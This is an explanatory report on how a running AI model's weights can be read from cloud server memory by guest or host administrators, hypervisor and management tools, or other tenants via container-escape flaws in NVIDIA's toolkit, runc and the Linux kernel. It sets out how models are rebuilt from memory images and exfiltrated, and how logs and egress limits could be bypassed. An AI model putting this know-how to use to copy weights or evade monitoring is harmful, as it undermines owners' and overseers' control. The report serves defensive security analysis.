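# Root access, hypervisor access and tenant isolation failures as ways to read AI model memory on cloud servers

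## Where does a running model sit in memory, and which software can read it?

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Many developers run their models on cloud servers, which another company owns and rents out, often to several customers at a time. While a model answers requests, its weights are in the server's memory. On an ordinary server they are unencrypted, so any software with access to that memory can read them directly. The model's security therefore depends on who controls such software and on how well the server isolates customers' programs from one another.

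*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes three parties usually involved in such a server: the model's owner, the users who send it their data, and the provider of the machines. The provider may run the finished service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock, or it may rent out virtual machines and GPUs on which the model's owner builds the service. In the rental arrangement, the owner controls the upper part of the software and the provider controls the lower part.

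### From the disk to the GPU

Encryption routinely protects data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (on a network). Data in use are harder to protect because, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a computer must decrypt data before it can work with them, and they are exposed in working memory during that time.

To produce each piece of text, the hardware multiplies the user's input, in numerical form, by the model's weights, layer after layer, so it needs both unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on data without decrypting them, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI services. The need also applies to the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the GPU with a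 disk or a network card, which only delivers data and so can handle ciphertext without ever having the key. A GPU computes on what it receives, so the code and data must be plaintext in its memory at runtime.

A model's trained weights start in a checkpoint file on an encrypted disk or in a storage service. When the model server (the program that loads the model and answers requests) opens this file, the provider's storage equipment or the operating system's disk driver may decrypt it. If the owner encrypted the file separately, the model server decrypts it. Either way, the plaintext ends up in the machine's main memory. *UMLoad* (2026) describes how llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, and comparable software commonly load the weights into GPU memory. The program maps the file into its own address range. Each access to that range brings part of the file into the page cache,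 an area of main memory where the operating system keeps the contents of files. The program then reserves GPU memory and copies the weights into it, either directly from the mapped file or through a staging buffer.

After a model's weights are copied to the GPU, a second copy can stay in main memory until the operating system needs the space. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) timed the startup of vLLM, a widely used model server, with the checkpoint files already cached in main memory. The weights of a 16-billion-parameter model reached the GPU in just under five seconds. Some serving systems deliberately make copies in advance to save startup time. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reviews several, including DeepServe, which preloads the models it expects to need into main memory, and WarmServe, which loads them onto idle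 GPUs. Encrypting these copies would take up some of the time they save, so a model's weights presumably often sit readable on a server before anyone is using the model.

Once loaded into GPU memory, the weights stay there unchanged while the model is in service. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, during which the parameters change continuously and the developer keeps them on a few tightly managed clusters. A GPU serving a model reads the weights for every piece of output but never alters them, and common software lays them out in large contiguous blocks. Someone who misses the loading can therefore read the same data an hour or a week later.

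### How large the target is

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model in Kabakibo and colleagues' tests occupies 3.6 GB. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a good reference point for larger models, has 70 billion parameters, and Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts its weights at 140 GB.

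A running model needs more memory than this figure, chiefly for the text it is currently processing. The hardware maker Lenovo adds 20 percent for this working memory, which brings the total to 168 GB, but a thief doesn't need that part. Operators can also shrink the model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization). Google Cloud's *Serving Llama2 70B on L4 GPUs* gives an example in which the same model, at four bits per weight, takes up 35 GB and runs on two small GPUs. The copy in memory may therefore be a quarter of the original size and slightly less accurate.

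The largest models are far bigger. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic put their size at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB.

### The layers of a server

Software on a cloud server lies in layers, and the lower layers have the greater powers. The host is the physical server together with the operating system that runs directly on it. On the host, a hypervisor creates guests, virtual machines with operating systems of their own, and decides which physical memory each guest may use. Customers install their software in a guest, often in containers: packaged programs that the operating system separates from one another although they all share its kernel, the core that manages memory and devices. For a model owner who rents a guest on an ordinary server, control and access look like this:

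| Layer | Who controls it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Application (the model server) | Model owner | Its own memory, weights included |
| Container | Model owner | The memory of the programs inside it |
| Guest kernel | Model owner | All memory of the guest and of the GPU assigned to it |
| Hypervisor | Provider | The memory of every guest on the server |
| Host kernel | Provider | The same, and GPU memory as well |
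| Firmware | Provider and hardware makers | Potentially all main memory, beneath the host kernel's controls |

Root, the highest administrative privilege in a Linux system, therefore exists at two levels. The customer has root in the guest, with access to everything in it, while the provider has root on the host and can access all the guests.

The line between hypervisor and host kernel varies by product. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* describes a hypervisor as fairly simple software. A guest runs most instructions directly on the processor, and the hypervisor intervenes only for sensitive ones, such as changes to the processor's control registers. To give guests disks and network connections, the host also runs device models, which are programs that imitate hardware. Xen and Hyper-V place this work in a privileged virtual machine, while KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, relies partly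 on the host's own kernel. A fair amount of code therefore has power over the guests, and much of it handles input from them.

Firmware is easy to forget because customers never see it. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who controls a host might also control its boot firmware and System Management Mode, a processor mode that operates beneath the operating system. They also list the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that lets staff manage the server remotely.

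Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, says in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless the customer uses confidential computing, which keeps a workload in hardware-protected memory. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for both data and models in *Ascend-CC*. Both groups have a protected alternative to promote, but the claim hardly depends on their word because it follows from how the hypervisor manages memory.

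### Two translations between a program and its memory

Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the processor converts to physical addresses using page tables. The kernel records in these tables where each block of virtual memory, called a page, is in physical memory. A program cannot reach a page that has no entry in its page tables. This is how the kernel keeps processes apart, including those in different containers.

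Inside a guest, this conversion yields only a "guest physical" address, which the guest's kernel treats as a real location. The processor then converts that address to an actual location in the host's memory, using tables that the hypervisor controls. Intel and AMD processors have built-in support for both steps. An intruder with root in one guest can rewrite its page tables to point at any address, but each address still goes through the second set of tables, which has entries only for memory that the host assigned to that guest. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires that a guest be unable to touch host memory not assigned to it.

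The hypervisor writes the second set of tables, which restrict the guest but not the hypervisor itself. Under KVM, a guest's memory is part of the address space of an ordinary process on the host, so a guest that holds a 140 GB model in main memory appears there as a process using a lot of memory. The host's kernel can swap that memory out, move it or merge identical pages, as it does with any other program's memory.

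With 4 KB pages, the 140 GB model fills about 34 million pages of 2,048 weights each. One wrong entry in the second set of tables would expose one such page, which is useless on its own. To get the model through address translation errors, an intruder needs either a flaw they can exploit repeatedly or one that gives them control of the tables themselves.

GPU memory lies outside this scheme because a GPU in a typical AI server has its own memory. The host usually gives a guest a GPU through passthrough, which assigns the whole physical device to one guest and lets that guest's drivers operate it almost directly. The GPU exposes its control registers and memory through windows on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, and the host maps these windows into the guest's address space. The GPU also fetches data from main memory without the processor's help. Another translation unit, the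 IOMMU, restricts those transfers to memory that the host has opened to the device.

Passthrough keeps other guests, but not the host, away from the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that in the GPU's ordinary mode, administrators on the host can freely read and change both its registers and its memory through the same windows. An untrusted hypervisor can also leak data moving between the processor and the GPU, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

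### Neighbours on the same machine

A tenant is a customer whose workload runs on a provider's infrastructure. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that stop tenants from reading or changing one another's data. How much these barriers must block depends on what the tenants share.

Containers from different tenants may run on one kernel, which is then the barrier between them. Tenants with separate guests share a host, and the hypervisor and its second address translation keep them apart. Tenants may also share a single GPU. NVIDIA's MIG feature divides its larger GPUs into as many as seven instances, and according to the *MIG User Guide* each instance has its own path through the GPU's memory system. Guests, containers or plain processes may use these instances, so the barrier between tenants on a divided GPU can be strong or weak. A tenant can also rent a whole server. On AWS "bare metal"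 machines, customers run their own hypervisor or none, so they also control the host kernel.

A model's size largely determines which of these it can use, because GPU memory is scarce. NVIDIA's *Google Cloud* guide to deploying models matches models to GPUs roughly as follows: up to 8 billion parameters on one 24 GB GPU, 13 to 30 billion on one 40 GB GPU, up to 70 billion on one 80 GB GPU, and up to 405 billion on eight 80 GB GPUs. The upper limits assume quantized weights, since 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Models of a few billion parameters therefore suit shared container platforms and smaller GPU instances. Mid-sized models tend to run in guests with one or a few GPUs, on servers whose other GPUs are available to other tenants. A guest with eight GPUs usually has the server to itself.

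The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for it to share a GPU. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists the largest instance short of the full device as 40 GB on an H100, 71 GB on the newer H200 and 90 GB on the B200. In 2024, Dhar and colleagues measured models of 8 and 13 billion parameters using over 90 percent of the memory on a 32 GB Huawei accelerator, and they called sharing an accelerator irrelevant for generative AI. That conclusion now looks too broad. Half a B200 has nearly three times the memory of the device they tested, and the four-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which needs about 42 GB with Lenovo's allowance for working memory, fits into a quarter of a B200. Their conclusion still holds for the biggest models. A trillion parameters at two bytes each need more memory than even a server with eight B200s has,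 and Google Cloud's *Best practices for optimizing large language model inference with GPUs* recommends the standard remedy of splitting a model that outgrows its GPU across several.

### From below and from the side

Someone who wants the weights of another party's running model could try to read them from a more privileged layer of the system or from another tenant's workload on the same server. The more privileged layers are the hypervisor, the host kernel and the firmware. The cloud provider legitimately controls these layers, and some of its staff may use that control, as may anyone who steals their credentials. These layers can read the memory of the software above them by design, so whoever controls one doesn't have to break through any barrier.

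Reading from the side means reading from another tenant's position, with no rights over the victim's memory, so some barrier has to fail first. If the attacker's code breaks out of a guest onto the host (a VM escape), or out of a container that runs directly on the host's kernel, the attacker may gain the same view as the provider, including all 140 GB. Other failures leave the attacker in the tenant's position and leak memory piece by piece, which makes the model's size an obstacle.

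Jain and colleagues also consider attackers who have physical access and tap the PCIe connection with a device, and attackers who reach GPU memory over the network that links accelerators. The network attack matters most for models that span many servers, because a tenant who uses every GPU in a server may still share racks and network switches with other tenants. Renting whole servers therefore blocks most attacks from other tenants, though the price makes sense mainly for large models. The provider's firmware and management controllers still run beneath the tenant's software.

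## What can an administrator with root or hypervisor access read?

Three kinds of administrator can read a running model's memory without breaking in: those with root in the owner's guest virtual machine, those with root on the host, and those who control the hypervisor and its management software. They differ in what else they can see, how much work it takes to turn the data into a usable model, and who might notice.

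### Root in the owner's own guest

An engineer who logs in to the guest as root can read all of the guest's memory and its GPU's memory, including the model weights and any decryption keys that programs in the guest are using.

An engineer in this position seldom needs to read memory, because the guest has to open the checkpoint file to load the model, and root can usually open it too. The file also lists the name and shape of every block of weights. Encrypting the file helps only while the key is kept elsewhere, and the guest needs the key each time it starts.

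Root access in the guest does not give access to other guests, the host's own memory or GPUs assigned to someone else. It is also limited to one server, so if the owner splits a model evenly across four machines, root on one of them gives access to only a quarter of the model. This second limit is weak in practice because an owner's staff often have the same access to every machine in a service.

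Anyone with root in the guest can copy the model even when the page tables, the hypervisor and the IOMMU all work correctly. This could be an employee, an intruder with the employee's password, or a malicious software package that runs as root. Encrypting the guest's memory against the host does not prevent this, because root in the guest can read the memory decrypted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which describes a service built on such encrypted guests, lists malicious guest images and vulnerable model-serving code among the threats that this encryption does not stop.

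Owners can build guests that nobody can log in to. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends preparing a disk image with only trusted software, read-only storage, a firewall inside the guest and no interactive access. Staff then manage the guest through API calls, a fixed set of requests that the system authenticates, authorises and logs. An engineer can still request a restart, for example, but has no command line for inspecting the guest.

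Locking administrators out of the model server makes faults harder to diagnose. Nobody can inspect the server in place, so engineers have to reproduce the fault elsewhere or ship a new image with better logging. Some people could also still expose the weights. Anyone who can slip a program into the next image can run it in the same environment as the weights, and whoever controls the decryption key can release it to the wrong machine. NVIDIA's document names a compromised key-release administrator as a remaining risk. Still, a handful of people who approve images and keys are easier to monitor than a whole operations team with root.

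### Root on the host

An administrator with root on the host can access the main memory and GPUs of every guest on the server. These reads don't appear in a guest's own logs, because they happen beneath the guest's kernel.

The guest's kernel can list the running programs and show which memory belongs to each, but the host administrator sees the guest's memory as a large range of unlabeled pages. To make sense of them, the administrator has to find and interpret the page tables, process lists and the model server's own records, which are somewhere among those pages in formats that depend on the software version. The administrator also sees only ciphertext on the provider's disks for files that the guest encrypts itself, though the key is in guest memory whenever the guest is using them.

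Quite a few people may have this kind of access. NVIDIA's document says that in a protected deployment, nobody with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre, including support staff, should see weights or keys. Some providers try to remove the role. AWS, for example, says it has no mechanism for its staff to log in to Nitro System hosts or read guests' memory.

### Management tools and the copies they make

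A large provider manages hosts through software that starts, moves and stops guests across a data centre. Someone with rights in that software may not have root on any host. If those rights include replacing the hypervisor's code, the person has nearly the same access as someone with root. With lesser rights, the person cannot read a chosen memory address but can start an operation that copies memory as part of its normal work.

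Several legitimate functions read memory, because it holds most of a running program's state. A debugger shows engineers the values a program is working with. A crash dump saves memory to a file so that engineers can find out what went wrong. A snapshot of a running guest must include its memory for the guest to resume from that point. Many clouds also use "snapshot" for a copy of a disk alone, which may contain the checkpoint file but not memory. Live migration moves a running guest to another host. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes how its system copies all the guest's memory to the new host while the guest keeps running, tracks the pages that change in the meantime, and then pauses the guest, typically for much less than a second, to send the rest.

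Memory dumps and snapshots can be easier to steal than the live memory they copy. Each is a file with its own access rules, and it may outlast the guest by months. People who can't log in to the host may be able to open it, for instance because they investigate crashes.

With GPU passthrough, the host has no general way to save the GPU's internal state and restore it on another machine. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration with GPU passthrough, and Google Cloud doesn't support live migration for any virtual machine with a GPU. Google Cloud instead stops the machine for maintenance, with an hour's notice for most GPU types and ten minutes' notice for some of the newest.

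With virtual GPUs, by contrast, NVIDIA's software on the host manages the device and presents a share of it to each guest, so it can also save and restore that share. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* covers moving these guests between hosts under KVM and VMware's vSphere. According to NVIDIA's *Suspend-Resume*, suspending a guest writes its entire state, including the GPU's, to disk. If a model is on the virtual GPU, this routine maintenance operation leaves a file containing all the model's weights.

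Crash dumps work with a passed-through GPU but usually miss its memory. *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019), an introduction to attacks on AI systems, points out that they mostly cover the memory on the mainboard. GPUs have their own dump function, which NVIDIA's release notes list as available even in the GPU's confidential mode. A full GPU dump can include the device's memory.

Several of the most convenient tools cannot read a model on a passed-through GPU, and larger models tend to run on such GPUs. I think this is weak protection, because it restricts only the management software and leaves root on the host as powerful as before. Main memory may also still hold the page-cache copy of the weights, in which case an ordinary dump of the guest contains the model.

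### From a memory image to a working model

To recover a model from a copy of memory, someone has to find the weights, work out how the software stored them and put them in order.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPU memory holds the weights as plain runs of numbers, with no sign of where one block ends and the next begins. The records that mark these boundaries are in main memory, so the paper's tool, built for forensic investigators, takes an image of both main memory and GPU memory. In the main memory image, it finds the Python process that runs the model, then uses Python's list of objects in use to find the object that represents the whole network. This object gives the names and shapes of the layers. The tool then looks for the block of weights that fits each layer, discards candidates that have the wrong shape or that the program has already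 released, and follows the remaining references into GPU memory.

The tool recovered all 30 models in the tests with every weight correct, and the copies ran on another machine. The largest model had 94.6 million weights, about one 740th of Llama 3 70B, and took just under six hours. A larger model has more data to copy but is not necessarily harder to reconstruct. The largest test model had over four times as many weights as another, yet recovery took only 1.6 times as long. Much of the difficulty lies in matching blocks to layers, and the largest test model had 940 references into GPU memory, while Llama 3 70B has only about 720 blocks of weights, though each is enormous.

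The weights may be stored in a different format in memory than in the file. *DeepSteal*, an attack study from 2021, describes how PyTorch, the framework underneath many model servers, handles models with 8-bit weights on an ordinary processor. At startup, PyTorch rearranges each layer into small chunks, and it uses this packed copy from then on. A thief who read the numbers in sequence would get them in the wrong order, but the packing code is public, so recovering the right order would take some time and little else. The format used by a developer's private serving software would be harder to work out, and neither study tested such software.

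An administrator who has copied a model's weights also needs the code to run them. Anyone can download the code for a standard architecture. For a customised one, *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the code from the same memory image and compare it with known public models. In the paper's example, the memory of a drone's vision system contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model. The model was a variant of the public model YoloV5, with nine added classes, eight added functions and three changed functions. The method worked on all 21 models tested, including Llama 3. It assumes a Python-based system and memory without hardware encryption.

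A model's weight values alone can reveal which family of models it comes from. *GPUBreach* (2026) compared simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their mean and spread, with those of public models. Fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 for similarity with their own family, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison took about 15 minutes. If a model was adapted from an open one, a thief can therefore use the open model as a template for the rest of the work, which isn't possible with a model trained from scratch.

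### Working from GPU memory alone

Jain and colleagues tested how much of a model an attacker could rebuild without an image of main memory. Their simulated attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair. They grouped neighbouring pages of GPU memory into segments, then tried different orders of the segments until the model gave the correct output. In about eight hours, this rebuilt up to 11 GB, or 16 layers of a Llama model.

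The contiguous layout of the weights made this possible. In the two models the researchers measured, over 90 percent of the address ranges were unbroken in physical memory, so there are few segments to put in order. Ten segments have 3.6 million possible orders, and thirteen have 6.2 billion. The researchers' defence scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pages. Even 64 MB of weights then becomes 32 pieces with about 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders, and the same search failed.

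Administrators rarely need trial and error, the crudest method, because anyone who can read the page mappings can look up the order. Jain and colleagues therefore limit their defence to people who see only raw memory, and exclude a compromised host, hypervisor or guest operating system.

Model servers commonly split larger models across GPUs, either by cutting each weight matrix into strips, one per GPU, or by giving each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Someone with memory images of all eight GPUs in a server must therefore also join the pieces correctly, using the model server's settings in main memory, which record how it split the model. A missing piece is a bigger problem. With strips from only seven of the eight GPUs, every layer has a gap, and the model is unlikely to work without further training. If a model spans several servers, the thief needs privileged access to each of them,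 so someone with rights in the provider's or owner's management software is better placed than an administrator of a single host.

### Getting the weights out

Reading the memory takes little time. Jain and colleagues put the time to copy 48 GB from a GPU at about 45 seconds. At that rate, 140 GB would take just over two minutes. They say a machine outside the serving system could do this, but the support for that claim is thin because the method needs a modified GPU driver and comes from a 2023 study of address translation inside GPUs. The figure is more convincing as an indication of what someone who controls the driver can do, and it is consistent with *GPUBreach*, where copying a GPU's entire memory took about a minute and a half.

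The copy then has to leave the server. At eight bits per byte, 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits, which takes 112 seconds to transfer at 10 Gbit/s and nearly 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. The table gives transfer times for other sizes and speeds, excluding overheads.

| Weights | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GB (70 billion parameters, four bits each) | 28 seconds | 5 minutes | 47 minutes | 8 hours |
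| 140 GB (70 billion, 16 bits) | 112 seconds | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| 2,000 GB (a trillion, 16 bits) | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 19 days |

At data-centre network speeds, stealing 140 GB takes minutes, so a person watching for alarms would have little time to respond. Limiting outgoing traffic is more promising, because a language model's normal output is tiny. A server producing 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, sends 40 kilobytes of text a second and would take about 40 days to send 140 GB. Formatting can multiply the traffic many times over, but a cap of 100 Mbit/s would still leave room for it while lengthening the theft from minutes to hours. A cap would help less for services that return images or video, because their normal output is much larger.

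The location of the limit and the logs matters as much as the numbers. Someone with root in the guest can switch off its firewall and edit its logs, so to protect against the owner's own staff, the limit must be enforced and the logs kept outside the guest, for instance in the provider's network. An administrator on the host can bypass the owner's controls by sending data over the host's own connection, which only the provider could notice.

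Detecting a copy of a guest's memory is harder for the provider because its network routinely carries bulk copies. A live migration also sends a guest's whole memory to another machine, so a large transfer is weak evidence of theft, and an unusual destination would be stronger evidence. Google Cloud records migrations in the customer's logs for that virtual machine. Reading GPU memory need not disturb the service, since Jain and colleagues found that the PCIe link was mostly idle once the weights had loaded. Filling the link with dummy traffic raised their copying time for 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, but it would not alert anyone to the copying.

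### Known cases of insider misuse

Court cases and news reports confirm that staff at hosting companies sometimes abuse their access. The best-documented examples are old, come from web hosting firms rather than the large AI clouds, and don't involve model theft.

The closest parallel concerns HostGator, a hosting company in Texas. In 2013, prosecutors charged a former mid-level administrator with installing a backdoor on more than 2,700 of its servers. Missouri State University's *employee allegedly installed backdoor on servers* (2013) reports that he had worked there for about five months and had obtained one of the company's digital keys for remote login, and that HostGator discovered the backdoor the day after he left. According to Bitdefender's *former hostgator employee charged for planting backdoor on 2700 servers*, the company's chief operating officer said the administrator had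 not accessed customers' content, though HostGator had an obvious interest in saying so. Even by the company's account, a mid-level employee had set up lasting access to thousands of servers.

The same company had an earlier insider case. A support technician left for a competitor in October 2007, and *Former Employee Indicted for Intentional Damage to Webhosting Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2008) dates the alleged intrusion to that month. He pleaded guilty to computer intrusion in November 2008, according to *Ex-Hostgator.com Employee Sentenced for Computer Intrusion* (U.S. Attorney's Office). At the Dutch host Verelox, a former administrator deleted customer data and wiped most of the servers, according to the company's statement in *Hosting Firm Restores Servers After Ex-Employee Deletes Everything* (Channel Futures).

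Two of these three cases involved damage, which customers notice at once. Copying a model's memory leaves the service running and the weights unchanged, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such copying doesn't happen.

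## How do containers on a shared GPU server fail to separate customers?

A container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine because all the containers on a machine share one kernel. The kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and the network, and limits its processor time and memory. An intruder who takes control of the kernel, or of a program that runs as root outside the containers, can reach every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and if an intruder takes control of it, the hypervisor's page tables still limit which memory the intruder can reach.

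A shared kernel is also more exposed to tenants than a hypervisor is. Programs in containers call the kernel constantly to open files, reserve memory or send data, whereas a hypervisor intervenes only for a guest's sensitive instructions. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a hostile tenant can search the code behind each one for bugs.

### The helper software between a container and its GPU

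GPU containers have a further weakness, because they must rely on software outside the container for access to the GPU and for libraries that match the machine's GPU driver. Most AI services use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a collection of open-source programs, for this.

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, describes the toolkit as adding a step to the creation of a container. Docker, a common program for managing containers, passes a request for a new container to runc, a small tool that creates it. Once runc has prepared the container, a helper program from the toolkit runs outside it with root privileges and places the GPU's files inside. Then runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the tenant's program.

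The container's files come from a container image, a package that the tenant supplies. The helper therefore works as root on files that the tenant chose, before some of the container's restrictions apply. If it handles those files unsafely, the tenant can gain the helper's root privileges.

Wiz reported a mistake of this kind to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. The helper checked certain files in the image and used them a moment later. A specially built image could change what the helper found in between, causing it to connect the machine's entire file system to the container. At first the tenant could only read these files, but Wiz used the machine's container management software to gain full control. In its demonstration, Wiz could then watch network traffic and debug running processes, which includes reading their memory.

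The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, scored 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's severity scale. NVIDIA released a corrected version on 26 September. Within a week, AWS had new machine images ready for its container services, but AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) explains that customers had to make the switch themselves.

The fix was incomplete. The security firm Trend Micro found that a crafted image could still access the machine's files (*Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*), so customers who had updated promptly in September 2024 were still running vulnerable software months later. NVIDIA gave the remaining flaw its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in version 1.17.4. According to Trend Micro, even that version is vulnerable if an operator turns on one optional feature.

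### The flaw of July 2025

NVIDIA disclosed another flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, on 15 July 2025. Wiz had found and reported it in May through the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published two days after NVIDIA's notice, explains the flaw.

Linux programs receive named settings, called environment variables, when they start, and some of these determine which code a program loads. One of the toolkit's helper steps took its settings from the tenant's container image and ran with the container's files as its working directory. The image could therefore supply both the setting and the code. Since the helper ran as root outside the container, the tenant's code did too.

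Wiz needed only three lines of instructions to build a working image. Unlike the 2024 flaw, this one did not require an attacker to win a race against the helper. The target machine only had to run the image, which could happen if a customer uploaded it to a hosting service or an engineer downloaded it from a public collection. The machine did not have to be reachable from the internet.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, gives NVIDIA's severity rating of 9.0 and notes that an attack is simple, requires few privileges and needs no action by the victim. The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across groups of machines, up to version 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version 25.3.1. Wiz's post also lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but this appears to be a mistake, since its instructions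 treat that version as the fixed one.

In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the 2025 flaw affects only machines that use the Container Device Interface, an alternative way of connecting devices to containers. CVE-2024-0132 did not affect machines using that interface, so an operator who adopted it after the 2024 flaw could have exposed their machines to the 2025 one.

Operators who couldn't update immediately could disable the faulty step. According to EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), EGI, a federation of scientific computing centres, gave its sites a week to patch, apply such a workaround or remove the software. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted no known exploitation in the MITRE record on 18 July, but Wiz had published the details only a day earlier.

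### What the 37 percent counts

Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and estimated that 37 percent could be vulnerable to the July 2025 flaw, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*.

The figure is a poor measure of how often one customer could have reached another's model. An environment here is presumably one organisation's cloud set-up, and many organisations run only their own containers. A container escape in such an environment may still let a malicious image take over a machine, but it crosses no boundary between customers. However, a hosting service with thousands of customers might also count as a single environment.

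Wiz had given a very similar figure for the 2024 flaw, over 35 percent. Both flaws affected every toolkit version up to the newest at the time, at least in some configurations, so both figures are probably close to the share of environments that have any version of the toolkit.

### A recurring pattern

Such flaws have continued to appear in NVIDIA's toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes one from July 2026 that again involves a gap between when the software checks something and when it uses it. An attack is harder to carry out than in 2025, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists no public exploit code or reported attacks.

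| Flaw | Made public | Severity | Last vulnerable toolkit version | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.1 | Gap between check and use |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.3 | The same gap, after an incomplete correction |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | Root program took settings from the tenant's image |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | Gap between check and use |

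Four serious flaws in 22 months suggest that the task itself is hard to do safely, and not only for NVIDIA. In November 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws in runc, the tool that creates the containers. SecurityWeek reported that malicious containers could use them to escape and gain root on the machine. Docker and Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across a group of machines, both rely on runc, so the flaws also affected servers without GPUs.

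### The Linux kernel flaws of spring 2026

The toolkit flaws bypass the kernel's barriers through a privileged program. In the spring of 2026, several flaws in the Linux kernel itself became public. AWS's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warns that the first, known as Copy Fail, could let a local user escalate their privileges. A local user is anyone who can run programs on the machine, including a tenant with a container, because the kernel treats programs in containers as ordinary processes.

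Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code that lets any user change the copies of files in the page cache, even files they may only read. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, warned users of its cloud service about the flaw and explains that a user can become root by altering the cached copy of a program that runs with root privileges. It says the flaw affected all major Linux distributions released since 2017.

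Containers share the kernel's page cache, and those built from the same base image can share files in it, so a change made from one container may affect a program in another. Becoming root inside a container is not always enough to escape it, because the kernel can withhold many of root's usual powers there. However, ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, links to a public demonstration of Copy Fail being used to escape a container on Kubernetes. According to a maintenance notice, Autopilot's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May 2026. Neither is a strong source, though the claims are plausible given how the flaw works.

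On 7 May, AWS warned of related flaws called Dirty Frag. According to *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), an attacker may gain access to kernel memory and so escalate their privileges if the machine lets ordinary users create certain network connections or create namespaces, the separate views of the system on which containers are built. Kernel memory includes every process's page tables, and an attacker who could change those freely could read the model in a neighbouring container. AWS does not say how much access Dirty Frag gives.

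AWS's bulletins don't mention container escapes or any danger to other customers, but they do show how many AI services depend on the affected kernels. *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists AWS's main container services (ECS, EKS and Fargate), its ready-made machine images for deep learning, and SageMaker, where customers train and run models.

Fixing all of these flaws took time. AWS had updates ready for its own version of Linux by 11 May, but on 13 May it still planned to fix Dirty Frag in ECS and EKS on 19 May and in Fargate on 25 May, 18 days after the first warning. SageMaker's model endpoints, the servers that answer requests, were to receive the fixed kernel if customers created, restarted or updated them after 20 May, and AWS promised to start patching existing endpoints as soon as it could. A kernel update usually takes effect only after a restart, so a model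 server that runs for weeks without one can easily miss an update.

Some machines go unpatched for much longer. In June 2026, the Taiwanese news site iThome reported on its *容器逃逸* ("container escape") page that CISA had warned of attackers exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022. The security firm Kaspersky had already linked that flaw to a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that others install.

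### What Wiz reached at AI hosting services

Wiz began researching NVIDIA's toolkit after investigating several AI hosting services, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Wiz says these providers tended to run customers' models and training jobs in containers, with several customers sharing the same GPU. Its researchers first looked at whether the GPU might expose one customer's models, prompts or training data to another, but set that question aside when they saw how many ways the toolkit offered to escape a container.

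Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several unnamed cloud providers. In some cases, Wiz could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. In its post on the July 2025 flaw, Wiz says similar container escapes had given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

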